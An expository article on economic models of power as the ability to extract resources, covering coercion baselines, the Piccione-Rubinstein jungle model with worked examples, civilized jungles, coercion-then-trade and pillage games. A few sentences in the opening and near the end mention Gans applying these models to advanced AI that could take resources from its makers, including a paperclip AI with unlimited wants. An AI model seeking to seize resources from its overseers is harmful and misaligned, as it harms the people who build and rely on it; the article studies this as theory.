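# Power as the ability to extract resources: formal definitions in economics and game theory, and their use for advanced AI

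## What a formal definition of power has to settle

One family of models in economics and game theory treats power as an agent's ability to take resources from others. Economists use these models to work out who ends up with what when some agents can take and others cannot stop them. They have studied theft, war, despotic rule and bargaining between employers and workers this way. Joshua Gans and others have since applied the idea to advanced AI, asking what a system could take from its makers if it were stronger than they are.

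Rival formal accounts define power as influence over what people do, weight in a vote, or the range of things an agent can achieve. Defining power by resources has the practical advantage that an observer can count them. But to count what a strong agent has taken, the observer must first decide, among other things, what the victim would otherwise have had.

### Two people, some grain and some oil

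An agent is anything that chooses between actions according to some ranking of their results: a person, a firm, a government, possibly a machine. In these models, a resource is something agents want that one agent cannot use without denying it to the others. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) therefore leaves out goods such as information, which many people can consume at once. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An allocation lists how much each agent holds, and it is feasible if the holdings add up to no more than the amount that exists.

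Suppose Ann has 12 kilos of grain, Ben has 6 litres of oil, and each person's utility is their kilos of grain multiplied by their litres of oil. Both start with a utility of zero because each lacks one of the goods. If each gives half of their good to the other, both have 6 kilos of grain and 3 litres of oil, and a utility of 18.

An allocation is Pareto efficient when no reallocation would make one person better off without making another worse off. The half-for-half swap takes Ann and Ben from an inefficient starting point to an efficient allocation. The allocation in which Ann holds everything, with a utility of 72 to Ben's zero, is also efficient, because any transfer that helped Ben would make Ann worse off. Efficiency doesn't depend on how people got their goods, so an allocation reached by robbery can be efficient.

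A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed on the swap, but each must send the goods without knowing whether the other has. If Ben sends his oil, Ann does better to keep her grain, because she then has 12 kilos of grain and 3 litres of oil, worth 36 to her instead of 18. The same is true for Ben, so it is not an equilibrium for both to send. It is an equilibrium for both to keep everything. If Ben sends nothing, Ann has no oil and therefore a utility of zero whatever she does, and Ben is in the same position if Ann sends nothing. Both can therefore end up with zero, even though the swap would give them 18 each.

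### Trade by consent

The standard model of a market removes that difficulty by assumption. In an exchange economy, as Osborne and Rubinstein set it out, every individual starts with secure ownership of a bundle of goods, her endowment, which the model takes as given. Each good has a price that individuals treat as beyond their control, and a person can exchange her endowment for any bundle that costs no more than the endowment is worth. These bundles make up her budget set. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation such that everyone has the best bundle they can afford and the total amount people want of each good equals the amount that exists.

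With the price of oil set at 1 per litre and the price of grain at p per kilo, Ann's endowment is worth 12p and Ben's is worth 6. Given their preferences, each spends half their wealth on each good, so Ann keeps 6 kilos of grain and Ben buys 3/p kilos. Demand for grain equals the 12 kilos available when 6 + 3/p = 12, which gives p = 1/2. At that price, they make the half-for-half swap.

No agent can coerce another here, because an agent can only choose from her budget set. That set always includes her own endowment, so she can refuse every trade and keep what she had, and no one ends up worse off than they started. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, observe that the usual game-theoretic approach also excludes coercion, since players act strategically and, in equilibrium, respond as well as possible to each other, but no player can force another into a particular action.

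Even when every trade is voluntary, one person's actions can leave another worse off. Osborne and Rubinstein also work through a case in which the two goods are useful only in equal amounts, so utility is the smaller of the two quantities. Ann starts with 12 kilos of grain and Ben with 6 of oil. Grain is in surplus, so its price falls to zero, and Ann ends with a utility of zero and Ben with 6. If Ann burns 7 kilos of her grain before the market opens, oil becomes the surplus good and its price falls to zero, so Ann ends with 5 and Ben with zero. She can do this only because the market is small enough for her stock of grain to affect the price. A definition of power based only on force would miss this case, because Ann makes Ben 6 units worse off without touching his oil or forcing him to trade.

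### The complaint that economists forgot about taking

People can make a living through voluntary exchange or by taking what others have produced. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, whose title essay was his 1993 presidential address to the Western Economic Association, Hirshleifer argued that economists had almost entirely overlooked the second way. He noted that "crime", "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the book from which the mainstream tradition descends. Yet taking from others and defending against it are responses to scarcity and involve rational choice, just as farming does. The important difference is that production and exchange increase total wealth, whereas conflict redistributes it and wastes some in the process.

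Hirshleifer granted that economists had studied crime, lawsuits, strikes and the pursuit of political favours, and he listed forerunners such as Thomas Schelling's 1960 book on threats and deterrence. But he objected that these remained separate topics, with no common theory of struggle to match the theory of exchange.

Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis came to a similar complaint by studying the labour market. In their 1992 account of power, which Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) quote in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, some agents influence the behaviour of others to their own advantage by threatening a sanction. In employment the obvious sanction is dismissal, which works if the worker would lose by having to go elsewhere. How far this account departs from the mainstream is debatable. *Misconceptions of Power*, a critique of Bowles and Gintis, argues that they share their conception of power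 with the free-market economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, for whom power cannot exist under perfect competition. On that reading, the two sides disagree only about how much of the real economy is competitive.

### Power as extraction

One agent has power over another to the extent that it can use force, threats or a stronger bargaining position to get resources that the other holds or would otherwise have had. This definition meets Hirshleifer's complaint. Piccione and Rubinstein use a stricter form, in which a stronger agent can take what a weaker one has.

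The ability to extract resources is power *over* someone. It differs from power *to* achieve things, which an agent can have with nobody else around. If Ann digs a well and doubles her harvest, she can do more than before and Ben has lost nothing. If she acquires the means to seize Ben's oil, she can also do more, but only by making him worse off. Both cases are gains in power if we measure it by what an agent can accomplish. Only the second is a gain under the extraction definition, although the well may matter later if the extra grain pays for weapons.

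Even power over others has more than one meaning. In *Mapping Power Relations*, De Luca (2025) finds that the definitions by Robert Dahl and several later writers share the idea of power as the capacity to change another's behaviour or welfare, usually to one's own benefit. He contrasts Marxist economics with the theory of voting. For Marxist economists, people are powerful when others are made to favour them, as workers favour the capitalist with unpaid labour time. In the theory of voting, power is the capacity to favour others by swinging a result. The ability to extract resources is power in the Marxist sense.

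An agent can also have power without using it. Richter and Rubinstein imagine a strong agent who wants a weaker agent's house. He appears at the door, and the occupant, seeing that he is stronger, moves out without a fight. *Sanctions*, a game-theoretic study of measures such as trade embargoes, shows that sanctions can extract concessions even when they hurt both sides. The threat alone can be enough if the sender makes the sanction depend on what the target does next. In *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, arming similarly serves as a deterrent and a bargaining tool even if open conflict never breaks out.

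Recorded seizures are a poor measure of power, because few occur where everyone knows who would win, and a peaceful handover can look like a gift or a trade. The modeller has to work out what would have happened if the weaker side had refused, which no record of events contains. Peace may also be expensive, since both sides pay for their weapons whether or not they fire them.

### The choices in every extraction model

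The one-sentence definition leaves at least six questions open. An author who does not discuss one of them still answers it implicitly, usually in the simplest way.

A formal definition of power has to settle who can take from whom. The simplest answer is to rank agents from strongest to weakest and assume that the stronger always wins, but a definition need not assume either a ranking or a certain outcome. Richter and Rubinstein describe three agents who differ in agility, speed and strength, where an agent beats another by being better in two of the three. The first can beat the second, the second can beat the third, and the third can beat the first, so they can't be ranked. A definition could also give each pair of agents a probability of winning instead of a certain winner.

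A formal definition of power has to settle whether agents can combine. The strongest agent is safe when everyone must act alone, but two weak agents who combine may overpower a strong one, and then have to worry about each other. Piccione and Rubinstein leave coalitions out of their basic model and point out that the standard exchange economy does too.

A formal definition of power has to settle how much someone must spend to take a resource. They may have to spend nothing, as when the occupant leaves without resisting. Otherwise the modeller needs a rule that links spending on arms to the chance of winning. *Economics of Conflict* likens such rules to production functions, the formulas that relate labour and materials to output. When taking requires spending, some things are no longer worth taking, and the contest uses up part of what the contestants want.

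A formal definition of power has to settle whether the victims produce goods and whether they can leave. A taker has no reason for restraint when the stock of goods is fixed, but a farmer who expects to lose the crop may not plant it. Hirshleifer notes more generally that the decision to plant or build depends on the ability to protect the investment. Escape also limits extraction. If Ben can move to a village where his oil would bring him a utility of 5, and Ann cannot stop him, then she cannot hold him below 5.

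A formal definition of power has to settle how much the powerful want. Suppose Ann can take whatever she likes but can use only 8 kilos of grain and 4 litres of oil. She takes those, and Ben keeps 4 kilos and 2 litres, for a utility of 8. Without the limit he gets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein impose such bounds, and they admit that without them the strongest agent would get all the resources and the model would be uninteresting. They defend the bounds by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They concede that a bounded desire for *wealth* is implausible, but reply that people want great wealth for status or for influence over collective decisions, motives that standard market models also omit. This defence is reasonable for food and houses, but much weaker for an agent that wants resources as a means to some further end, because such an agent may never have enough.

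The sixth choice is the baseline, the level of resources against which one measures a loss.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

To decide whether a proposal is a threat, most philosophers since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay have compared the victim's situation after the proposal with some baseline situation before it, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, describes a dispute over which baseline to use. Nozick used the normal and expected course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but has only made them a poorer offer. He preferred to use what remains when the proposer's own contribution is subtracted. The choice of baseline needs some limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mention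 one from the philosopher Michael Gorr, without which a shopkeeper who refuses to give his goods away would count as threatening his customers.

Economists face the same question whenever one side of a bargain is desperate. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, asks whether a wage bargain is coercive if the worker's only alternative to a low-paying job is starvation. Nozick said no, because the capitalist acts within his rights. Zimmerman observes that this makes coercion a moral concept, because we have to know who is entitled to what before we can tell whether anyone was coerced. Folbre (2019) defines exploitation as an unfair division of the gains people make by coordinating.

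A small example shows how much these approaches differ. A worker used to grow 5 bushels a year on open land. A landowner fenced most of it, and the worker can now grow 1 bushel a year on the strip outside the fence. The landowner grows 4 when he works alone, and together they produce 10. He paid her 4 bushels last year and offers 3 this year. She accepts because 3 is more than the 1 she could grow on her own.

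| Baseline for the worker | Bushels | Extracted from her at a wage of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What she can grow alone now | 1 | Nothing; she gains 2 |
| An equal split of the gains from working together | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Last year's wage | 4 | 1 |
| What she could grow before the fence | 5 | 2 |

The figure of 3.5 is what she could get alone plus half the joint gain. Apart they produce 5 bushels and together 10, so the gain is 5 and half of it is 2.5. Equal division is only one way to define a fair split, and it does not avoid the dispute about the fence. If her old harvest of 5 replaces the 1 and his 4 stays the same, the joint gain shrinks to 1, her fair share rises to 5.5, and the amount extracted becomes 2.5. Frankfurt's subtraction is similarly ambiguous, because she has 1 bushel if only the landowner's offer is removed and 5 if the landowner and the fence are removed too.

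The choice of baseline doesn't matter when a gunman takes a wallet. The victim has lost its contents whether we compare the outcome with what she expected, what she had a right to, or what she would have had if the gunman had stayed at home. The baselines give different answers in bargaining, where the stronger side adds something of its own and may also have shaped the weaker side's alternatives. Models of pure seizure can also lack a clear baseline. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model of a coercive economy, which they call a jungle, a ranking by strength replaces initial endowments. One can therefore calculate what each agent ends up holding, but calculating anyone's loss requires specifying what they held before.

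## Ranking agents by who can take from whom: the jungle model

The simplest extraction model is the jungle of Piccione and Rubinstein. It keeps the agents, preferences and total stock of goods of an exchange economy, but replaces endowments with a ranking by strength. Nobody owns anything, and agents hold goods only as long as no stronger agent wants them.

### The parts of the model

A jungle has N agents, K goods and a total bundle, which lists how much of each good exists. Each agent can compare any two bundles, prefers more of every good to less, and doesn't change her ranking abruptly when a bundle changes slightly. The bundles she is able to consume form her consumption set, which is bounded. If the set contains two bundles, it also contains every weighted average of them, and if it contains a bundle, it also contains every smaller one.

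The strength relation orders the agents from 1, the strongest, to N, the weakest, without ties or cycles, and everyone knows the order. If agent i is stronger than agent j, i can take anything j has, and j can take nothing from i.

An allocation gives each agent i a bundle x_i from her consumption set and may leave a remainder x_0 that nobody holds. It is a jungle equilibrium if no agent can do better by adding to her own bundle either the unclaimed goods or the goods of one weaker agent. In symbols, there must be no agent i and no bundle y in her consumption set that she prefers to x_i and for which

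y ≤ x_i + x_0, or y ≤ x_i + x_j for some weaker agent j.

The inequality sign means that the agent can leave behind or throw away whatever she can't use. The definition describes an equilibrium but not the seizures that lead to it.

### Serving the strongest first

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a jungle equilibrium always exists by constructing one. Agent 1 takes her best bundle from all the goods, agent 2 takes his best bundle from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Economists call this procedure serial dictatorship. No agent then wants to take from a weaker one, because everything the weaker agents hold was available when she chose.

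Suppose there are ten units of a single good, and agents 1, 2 and 3, ranked from strongest to weakest, can consume at most 5, 4 and 3 units. Agent 1 takes 5, agent 2 takes 4 and agent 3 gets the remaining 1. Together they could have consumed 12 units, so the weakest agent bears the whole shortage of two. Richter and Rubinstein give a general version in which agents take slices of a pie in order of strength. Each takes the slice he likes best, until one agent finds less than he wanted. He gets what is left, and everyone weaker gets nothing.

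The limits on consumption affect the result as much as the ranking does. With the same ranking, the allocation would be 8, 2 and 0 if agent 1 could consume 8 units, and 10, 0 and 0 if she had no limit.

### Robbing one victim at a time

Under the definition, an agent can take from only one weaker agent at a time, which can produce extra equilibria. An example from Richter and Rubinstein has three agents and one unit of each of three goods. Each agent can consume at most one unit in total, and utility is the sum of the three quantities plus their product. Suppose each agent holds all of a different good, giving everyone a utility of 1. Agent 1 would prefer a third of a unit of every good, which would give her a utility of 1 + 1/27, but she would have to rob both others to get it. If she robs only one, she still lacks a good, so the product stays at zero and she gains nothing. The allocation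 is therefore a jungle equilibrium. Serial dictatorship would instead give everyone a third of each good, which all three prefer.

Piccione and Rubinstein rule this out by assuming a "smooth" jungle. There, each agent's utility function is differentiable and rises with every good, she strictly prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one, and the boundary of her consumption set has no kinks. The three-good example violates the mixture condition, because an agent with none of the third good doesn't care how she divides one unit between the other two.

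A smooth jungle has exactly one equilibrium, the one that serial dictatorship produces. To see why, suppose an agent could do better with goods that weaker agents hold. If she has room to consume more, she can gain by taking a little of any such good from one of them. If she is at her limit, she must give up some goods to make room for others. At least one good she wants more of must add more utility per unit of capacity than at least one good she wants less of, or the whole change could not be an improvement. She can therefore gain by giving up a little of the second good for a little of the first. One weaker agent, or the unclaimed pile, can supply the small amount she needs. So if an agent cannot gain by taking from any one weaker agent or from the unclaimed pile, she cannot gain by taking from all of them together.

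### Why the allocation is efficient

The equilibrium that serial dictatorship produces in a smooth jungle is Pareto efficient. Suppose some other feasible allocation made at least one agent better off and nobody worse off. The strongest agent whose bundle differs between the two allocations could have chosen her new bundle when her turn came, because everyone stronger has the same bundle in both. She chose her single best option instead, so she must be worse off in the new allocation, which contradicts the assumption.

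The corresponding proof for markets uses prices. Anything a person prefers to her equilibrium bundle must cost more than she can afford, so an allocation that improved on the equilibrium would cost more in total than the existing goods are worth. The jungle proof instead requires only that agents choose in a fixed order and that each has a single best choice.

### Three houses, by force and by trade

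The comparison with trade is easier to follow when the goods are houses, because each agent can occupy only one. Osborne and Rubinstein (2020) use this version to teach students in *A jungle*, and they assume that every agent prefers any house to none.

Suppose three agents rank three houses from best to worst. Agent 1 ranks them A, B, C; agent 2 ranks them A, C, B; and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. If agent 1 is the strongest and agent 3 the weakest, agent 1 takes A, agent 2 takes C because A is gone, and agent 3 is left with B. This allocation is the jungle equilibrium.

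Now suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own houses C, B and A respectively and can only trade. Agent 1 wants agent 3's house A, and agent 3 wants agent 1's house C, so they swap. Agent 2 also wants A, but he has only B to offer, and nobody wants it. Agents 1, 2 and 3 therefore end up with A, B and C. This is a competitive equilibrium at prices of 2 for A and C and 1 for B, because agent 2 can't afford either of the other houses. The general method, which Richter and Rubinstein credit to David Gale, is to find a cycle of owners who each most want the next one's house, carry out the exchange, remove those owners and houses, and repeat.

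Both outcomes are efficient, but in the market agent 2 falls from his second choice to his third and agent 3 rises from his third choice to his first. Agent 2 does better than agent 3 in the jungle because he is stronger, but worse in the market because of how the other agents rank his house.

As a result, a better endowment can leave its owner worse off in a market, as Richter and Rubinstein point out. In the three-house example, suppose agent 1 starts with house B instead of C, his least favorite, and agent 2 starts with C. Agents 2 and 3 then swap, so agent 2 gets A and agent 1 keeps B. If agent 1 had started with C, he would have ended up with A, his favorite. In the housing jungle, by contrast, moving up the ranking never hurts an agent, because he chooses earlier from a larger set.

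Richter and Rubinstein also describe one way people might reach the jungle equilibrium. Everyone starts homeless. At each stage, every homeless agent goes to the house he likes best among those that are empty or have a weaker occupant, and the strongest arrival gets it. With three houses, agents 1 and 2 first go to A while agent 3 goes to C. Agent 1 wins A. Agent 2 then evicts agent 3 from C, and agent 3 moves into B. In general, the process reaches the jungle equilibrium in at most as many stages as there are agents.

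### Which efficient allocations a ranking can produce

Economics has two welfare theorems about markets. The first is that a competitive equilibrium is efficient. The second is that, under suitable conditions, any efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if people start with the right endowments. A government that wants a particular efficient outcome can therefore redistribute endowments and then let people trade. The jungle version of the second theorem would be that any efficient allocation is the jungle equilibrium for some ranking of the agents.

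The theorem is true for houses. In any efficient assignment, at least one agent must have his favourite house. Otherwise, we could start with any agent, go to the occupant of his favourite house, then to the occupant of that person's favourite, and so on until someone appeared twice. The people in this loop could exchange houses and all be better off, so the assignment would not have been efficient. We can therefore rank an agent who has his favourite house as the strongest, remove him and his house, and repeat the argument to find the next strongest.

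It is false for divisible goods, because there are finitely many rankings and usually infinitely many efficient allocations. The table gives the results of all six rankings for the two examples, in the order agent 1, agent 2, agent 3.

| Strength, strongest first | Ten units, capacities 5, 4, 3 | Three houses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 1 | A, C, B |
| 1, 3, 2 | 5, 2, 3 | A, B, C |
| 2, 1, 3 | 5, 4, 1 | B, A, C |
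| 2, 3, 1 | 3, 4, 3 | B, A, C |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5, 2, 3 | A, B, C |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 3 | B, A, C |

Three of the six possible house assignments are efficient, and each appears in the table. With ten units, every division that uses the whole stock within the capacities is efficient, including 4, 3 and 3. No ranking produces that division, because a ranking always puts the whole shortage of two units on one person. Ann and Ben's half-for-half swap of grain and oil is also efficient, but no ranking produces it if neither has a limit, because the stronger would take everything.

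So a ranking is a much less precise tool than a distribution of property for determining who gets what. In separate closing comments to the 2007 article, Piccione adds that if nobody in a jungle can redistribute power, nobody can redistribute resources either.

### Strength and wealth

Strong agents get first choice. To test whether this makes them rich, Piccione and Rubinstein treat the jungle equilibrium as a set of endowments and look for prices at which nobody wants to trade. They define an agent's wealth as the value of her holdings at those prices.

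For houses, there are always prices that make stronger agents richer, but sometimes other prices make them poorer. For example, if the strongest agent's favorite house is everyone else's last choice, that house can have the lowest price and still attract no other buyer.

In a variant from Richter and Rubinstein, the strongest agent is among the poorest at *every* set of supporting prices. Four agents choose between two clubs with two places each. Agent 1, the strongest, prefers club a, and the others prefer club b. Agent 1 joins a, agents 2 and 3 fill b, and agent 4 is left with a. Since agent 4 would rather be in b, he will stay in a only if a place in b costs more. Agent 1 could have joined either club but holds one of the cheaper places, because prices depend on demand and she prefers the club that fewer agents want.

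Strength and wealth go together when all agents have the same preferences and the same consumption set, provided that supporting prices exist. A weaker agent would then like a stronger agent's bundle at least as much as his own. If the stronger agent's bundle cost less than his own, he could afford a mixture of the two that he preferred to his own. He would then want to trade, which contradicts the assumption that the prices support the allocation.

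Supporting prices need not exist for divisible goods, because an agent at her consumption limit may not respond to prices in the usual way. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, two agents value goods 2 and 3 identically, and each can consume three units in total. The strong agent reaches her limit with one unit of each of the three goods, and she will keep equal amounts of goods 2 and 3 only if their prices are equal. The weak agent gets the leftovers, 1.5 units of good 2 and 1 unit of good 3, which leaves him below his limit. At equal prices he would want to even out his holdings, so no prices work for both agents. Piccione and Rubinstein show that a smooth jungle still has a sequence of prices along which agents' demands approach what they hold. Along this sequence, the goods that a stronger agent uses up become infinitely expensive relative to those that a weaker agent uses up.

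They also describe a market that works like a jungle. A chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, and merchants with different amounts of gold want only houses. The richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite of the rest, and so on. The merchants would get the same houses in a jungle where they had expelled the chief and richer merchants were stronger.

### Where efficiency fails

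The efficiency proof relies on each agent having a single best choice. If agent 1 is indifferent between two houses and agent 2 is not, agent 1 may settle in the one agent 2 prefers. Agent 2 can't evict her, and she has no reason to move. This is a jungle equilibrium, although a swap would help agent 2 and leave agent 1 no worse off.

Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in the Jungle*, show how much the model's results depend on these assumptions about preferences. They keep the strength relation but give every agent some initial holdings and let people want goods in fixed proportions. Suppose a strong agent with no shoes wants a pair, and one weaker agent holds a left shoe while another holds a right shoe. Under Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, she can take from only one agent at a time, so she takes nothing, because one shoe is useless to her without the other.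 Houba and colleagues fix this by letting an agent take from several others at once. The equilibria are then exactly the allocations that serial dictatorship can produce, even without smoothness.

Some of those allocations are still inefficient. In another of their examples, there are in effect two left shoes and one right shoe, and the strong agent cares only about complete pairs. She takes one pair and may also keep some or all of the spare left shoe. The weaker agent would value it but can't take it from her. The allocation would become efficient only if she gave him what she kept of it, and she has no reason in the model to do so. *Stone Age Equilibrium* (Houba and Weikard, 2009) had already modelled this power to withhold goods, in a society with both coercive and voluntary exchange. Every equilibrium there is weakly efficient, which means only that no other allocation would make everyone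 strictly better off.

Sometimes a gift is not enough and the agents must trade. Suppose there are 6 kilos of grain and 6 litres of oil. The strong agent can consume 6 units in total and doesn't care about the mix, while the weak agent's utility is his grain multiplied by his oil. If the strong agent happens to take all the grain, the weak agent has only oil and a utility of zero. Trading 3 litres of oil for 3 kilos of grain would raise his utility to 9, and the strong agent would lose nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein see no role for trade in a smooth jungle, but in cases like this one the agents need voluntary exchange to correct the inefficient allocation that coercion leaves.

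Production makes the problem more common. Piccione and Rubinstein replace the fixed stock with the set of bundles that the economy can produce, and let agents make claims on it in order of strength. Smooth jungles again have a unique, efficient equilibrium, provided the economy can make more of any one good by making less of any other single good. Piccione notes in his closing comments that this treatment avoids the question of who chooses the inputs. Suppose agent 1 wants four hot meals, which can be cooked with either wood or oil, and agent 2 has a use for oil but none for wood. Agent 1 is equally well fed either way, so if she burns the oil, agent 2 is worse off and she is no better off.

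An equilibrium may not exist if people care about who lives where. Richter and Rubinstein put three houses in a circle and assume that a stronger agent can force a weaker one to exchange houses. Agent 1 wants to live just clockwise of agent 2, and agent 2 wants to live just clockwise of agent 1. Agent 3, who is weaker than both, always has the house that one of them wants, so that agent forces an exchange.

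### A fixed ranking, free seizure and limited wants

Piccione and Rubinstein admit that their notion of power is crude, but they usually defend it by saying that the standard market model makes the same simplifications. The jungle model takes strength as given, just as the market model takes endowments as given. It also assumes that taking uses no resources, which the market model assumes about trading and enforcing property rights. This defence works well for comparing two equally simple models, but it gives no reason to think that either describes a real conflict.

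The main results require the ranking to be complete and free of cycles. If three agents can beat one another in a circle and all want the same house, one of them can always evict the occupant, so there is no equilibrium. *Pareto-minimality in the jungle* (Crettez, 2020) allows some agents to be equally strong. Equilibria still exist, but there may be several and they need not be efficient. For example, if equals can't take from each other, two equals might each occupy the house the other prefers.

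Strength may also depend on what the agents are fighting over. Someone who knows a building well may be able to defend it against a person who would beat him anywhere else. Richter and Rubinstein show that equilibria still exist when each house has its own ranking of the agents, because the problem is then the same as matching two groups that both have preferences, such as students and colleges. But the equilibrium may no longer be unique. Suppose agent 1 prefers house a and agent 2 prefers house b, while agent 2 is stronger at a and agent 1 is stronger at b. It is an equilibrium for each to have his favourite, but also for each to have the other's favourite, because neither can take the house he prefers from its stronger occupant.

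Rubinstein answers the objection that conflict wastes resources by arguing that nobody needs to fight when everyone knows who would win, and that societies often have rituals that help people recognise who is stronger. He adds that markets also waste resources when people lack information, and that trade has costs too. This is a good defence of treating seizure as costless when everyone can see who is stronger, but not when the two sides disagree about who would win or when moving even an unresisting occupant is costly. In the three-house example, agent 2 gets C by evicting agent 3. If the trouble of evicting him outweighed agent 2's preference for C over B, agent 2 would move into B instead, and force would produce the same allocation as trade: A, B, C. Contest models make such costs explicit.

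Rubinstein also answers the objection that markets, unlike jungles, encourage people to produce. He says that jungles encourage people to become stronger, and that strength is an asset to a society that may have to defend itself against invaders. But the allocation within the society depends only on how people rank in strength. If everyone became twice as strong, the allocation would stay the same, and the effort would have been wasted unless outsiders attacked.

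The model depends most on its assumption that wants are limited. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the bounds could be read as limits on what an agent can protect, rather than physical limits on what it can consume. That reading would cover agents with endless wants, including the paperclip-making AI in Gans's adaptation of the model, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that it undermines efficiency. For example, if there are 14 units and the three agents can guard 5, 4 and 3 of them, two units go unused even though all three agents would like to have them.

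### A lecture at the University of the Jungle

Piccione and Rubinstein signed separate conclusions, which describe the article's purpose differently. Piccione writes that the aim is to study an environment in which coercion governs transactions. Rubinstein writes that the article is not purely a study of the jungle economy and calls it "only a rhetorical exercise", meant to expose the implicit message that students of microeconomics receive. When he lectures on the model, he asks the audience to imagine they are in the first class of an economics course at the University of the Jungle.

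An ordinary economics course defines a competitive equilibrium, proves that it exists and then presents the welfare theorems. Students may conclude that economists have proved markets to be good. The jungle course follows the same steps and proves the same kind of theorem about an economy where the strong take from the weak, so efficiency can't be the reason to prefer a market to a jungle. Rubinstein says he is not arguing for the jungle. He thinks the comparison between the two depends on what people start with. A market outcome may be acceptable if the initial holdings reflect values we want to promote, and much less so if people got their wealth unfairly or dishonestly.

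This purpose explains why the authors choose symmetry with the market over realism whenever the two conflict. Rubinstein did not claim that the jungle predicts who will get what, so anyone who uses it that way has to defend its assumptions on other grounds.

### Power that needs a justification

In many organisations, a powerful person has to give a reason for taking something. Rubinstein and Yildiz (2022), in *Equilibrium in a civilized jungle*, add to the housing jungle a list of accepted criteria, such as education or wealth, each of which ranks the agents. An agent can justify holding an object if at least one criterion puts him alone at the top of the group containing him and everyone who envies him. In a civilised equilibrium, each agent is the strongest member of this group who could justify having what he holds.

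If strength is an accepted criterion, the result is the ordinary jungle equilibrium. If the only criterion ranks everyone without ties, people choose in that order and strength stops mattering. Both results are efficient. With several criteria, there may be no equilibrium, or only an inefficient one. In one example with four agents and two criteria, the two strongest agents each end up with the object the other prefers. The strongest can't justify taking the one he wants, because two other agents also want it and each beats him on one of the criteria. Restricting power to what people can justify may be fairer, but it removes the ordinary jungle's guarantee of efficiency.

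### Force as a preparation for trade

Many real conflicts mix force with bargaining. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025), a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper, limits what the stronger agent can impose and lets the two sides trade afterwards. The allocations she can impose form what the paper calls the coercion set. Property rights protect everything outside it.

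The worked example has four units of each of two goods, and agent 2 starts with all of them. Agent 1 is stronger and can force any allocation in which four times her amount of good 1 plus three times her amount of good 2 is at most 16. Her utility is the product of her two quantities, and agent 2's is the sum of the square roots of his. In every efficient allocation, each agent has as much of good 1 as of good 2.

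Without trade, agent 1 takes the bundle she likes best in the coercion set, which is 2 units of good 1 and 8/3 units of good 2, for a utility of 16/3. This is the jungle allocation, and it is inefficient. Suppose agent 2 can then make a take-it-or-leave-it trade offer. Agent 1 still takes the jungle allocation first, because agent 2's offer will leave her with no more utility than she already has. After the trade, she has about 2.31 units of each good and he has about 1.69.

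If agent 1 makes the offer instead, she first takes 1 unit of good 1 and all 4 units of good 2. Her utility from that bundle is only 4, less than she would get from the jungle allocation. But it leaves agent 2 with 3 units of good 1 and none of good 2, the worst position she can force on him, so he will accept very little. She offers him 0.75 units of each good and keeps 3.25, for a utility of about 10.6. With the same physical strength, agent 1 extracts either 2.31 or 3.25 units of each good, depending on who makes the offer. Houba and Luttens conclude that the jungle allocation is rarely the right starting point for modeling the trade that follows.

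The result holds only if agent 1 cannot use force again after the two trade. Otherwise, she could take back some of what she gave up. The result also implies limits on what a government can achieve by redistributing property. If a government chose an efficient allocation that left agent 1 with 2 units of each good, that allocation would lie inside the coercion set, and she would take more.

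## Letting agents join forces: pillage games

If weak agents can combine, who can take from whom depends on more than a fixed ranking of individuals. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and a group is as strong as its members' total. Agent 1 can rob either of the others, as in the jungle model, but agents 2 and 3 together have a strength of 7 and can rob him. Agent 2 then no longer needs agent 3 and can rob her too. If agent 3 expects this, she may refuse to help. A modeller who allows coalitions therefore has to specify how strong each group is and what its members expect to happen after they win.

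Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, introduced pillage games as a model of anarchy in Hobbes's sense, with no state to protect property. Any coalition can take wealth from any less powerful coalition, at no cost and with certainty. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, concede that the name may mislead, since they have in mind contests in which everyone knows who would win. For example, merchant ships surrender to pirates without a fight, and opponents of a new government pay their taxes because they know its supporters are more powerful.

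### Power functions and domination

Total wealth is 1, and an allocation w lists each agent's share. A power function assigns a number π(C, w) to every coalition C at every allocation. Adding a member or making some members richer must never reduce a coalition's power. If every member becomes richer, the coalition's power must strictly rise. These conditions imply that a coalition's power depends only on what its own members hold.

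To compare w with another allocation w′, let W be the agents who would gain from the change and L the agents who would lose. The allocation w′ dominates w if

π(W, w) > π(L, w).

Both sides fight with the wealth they have before the change. Agents whose wealth would stay the same don't take part, and if the two sides are equally powerful, those who would lose wealth keep it. Unlike in the jungle, a successful robbery can make the winners more powerful, so a small theft can make a larger one possible.

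### Three people whose power is their wealth

In Jordan's leading example, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Jordan had earlier presented this case in *Majority rule with dollar voting* (2003) as a majority game in which each player's voting strength equals their wealth.

With three agents, nobody can take anything at (1, 0, 0), because agents 2 and 3 have no power. Nobody can take anything at (1/2, 1/2, 0) either, because agents 1 and 2 are equally powerful and agent 3 has no power to add to either side. These two allocations and their reorderings make up the core, the set of allocations that no other allocation dominates. The allocation (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is outside the core, because agent 1 can rob agent 2 and reach (3/4, 0, 1/4).

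The core rules out an allocation if any robbery could upset it, even if the result would not last. The stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s, is more permissive. A set of allocations is stable if no allocation in the set dominates another (internal stability) and every allocation outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it (external stability). Every stable set contains the core, since nothing dominates a core allocation.

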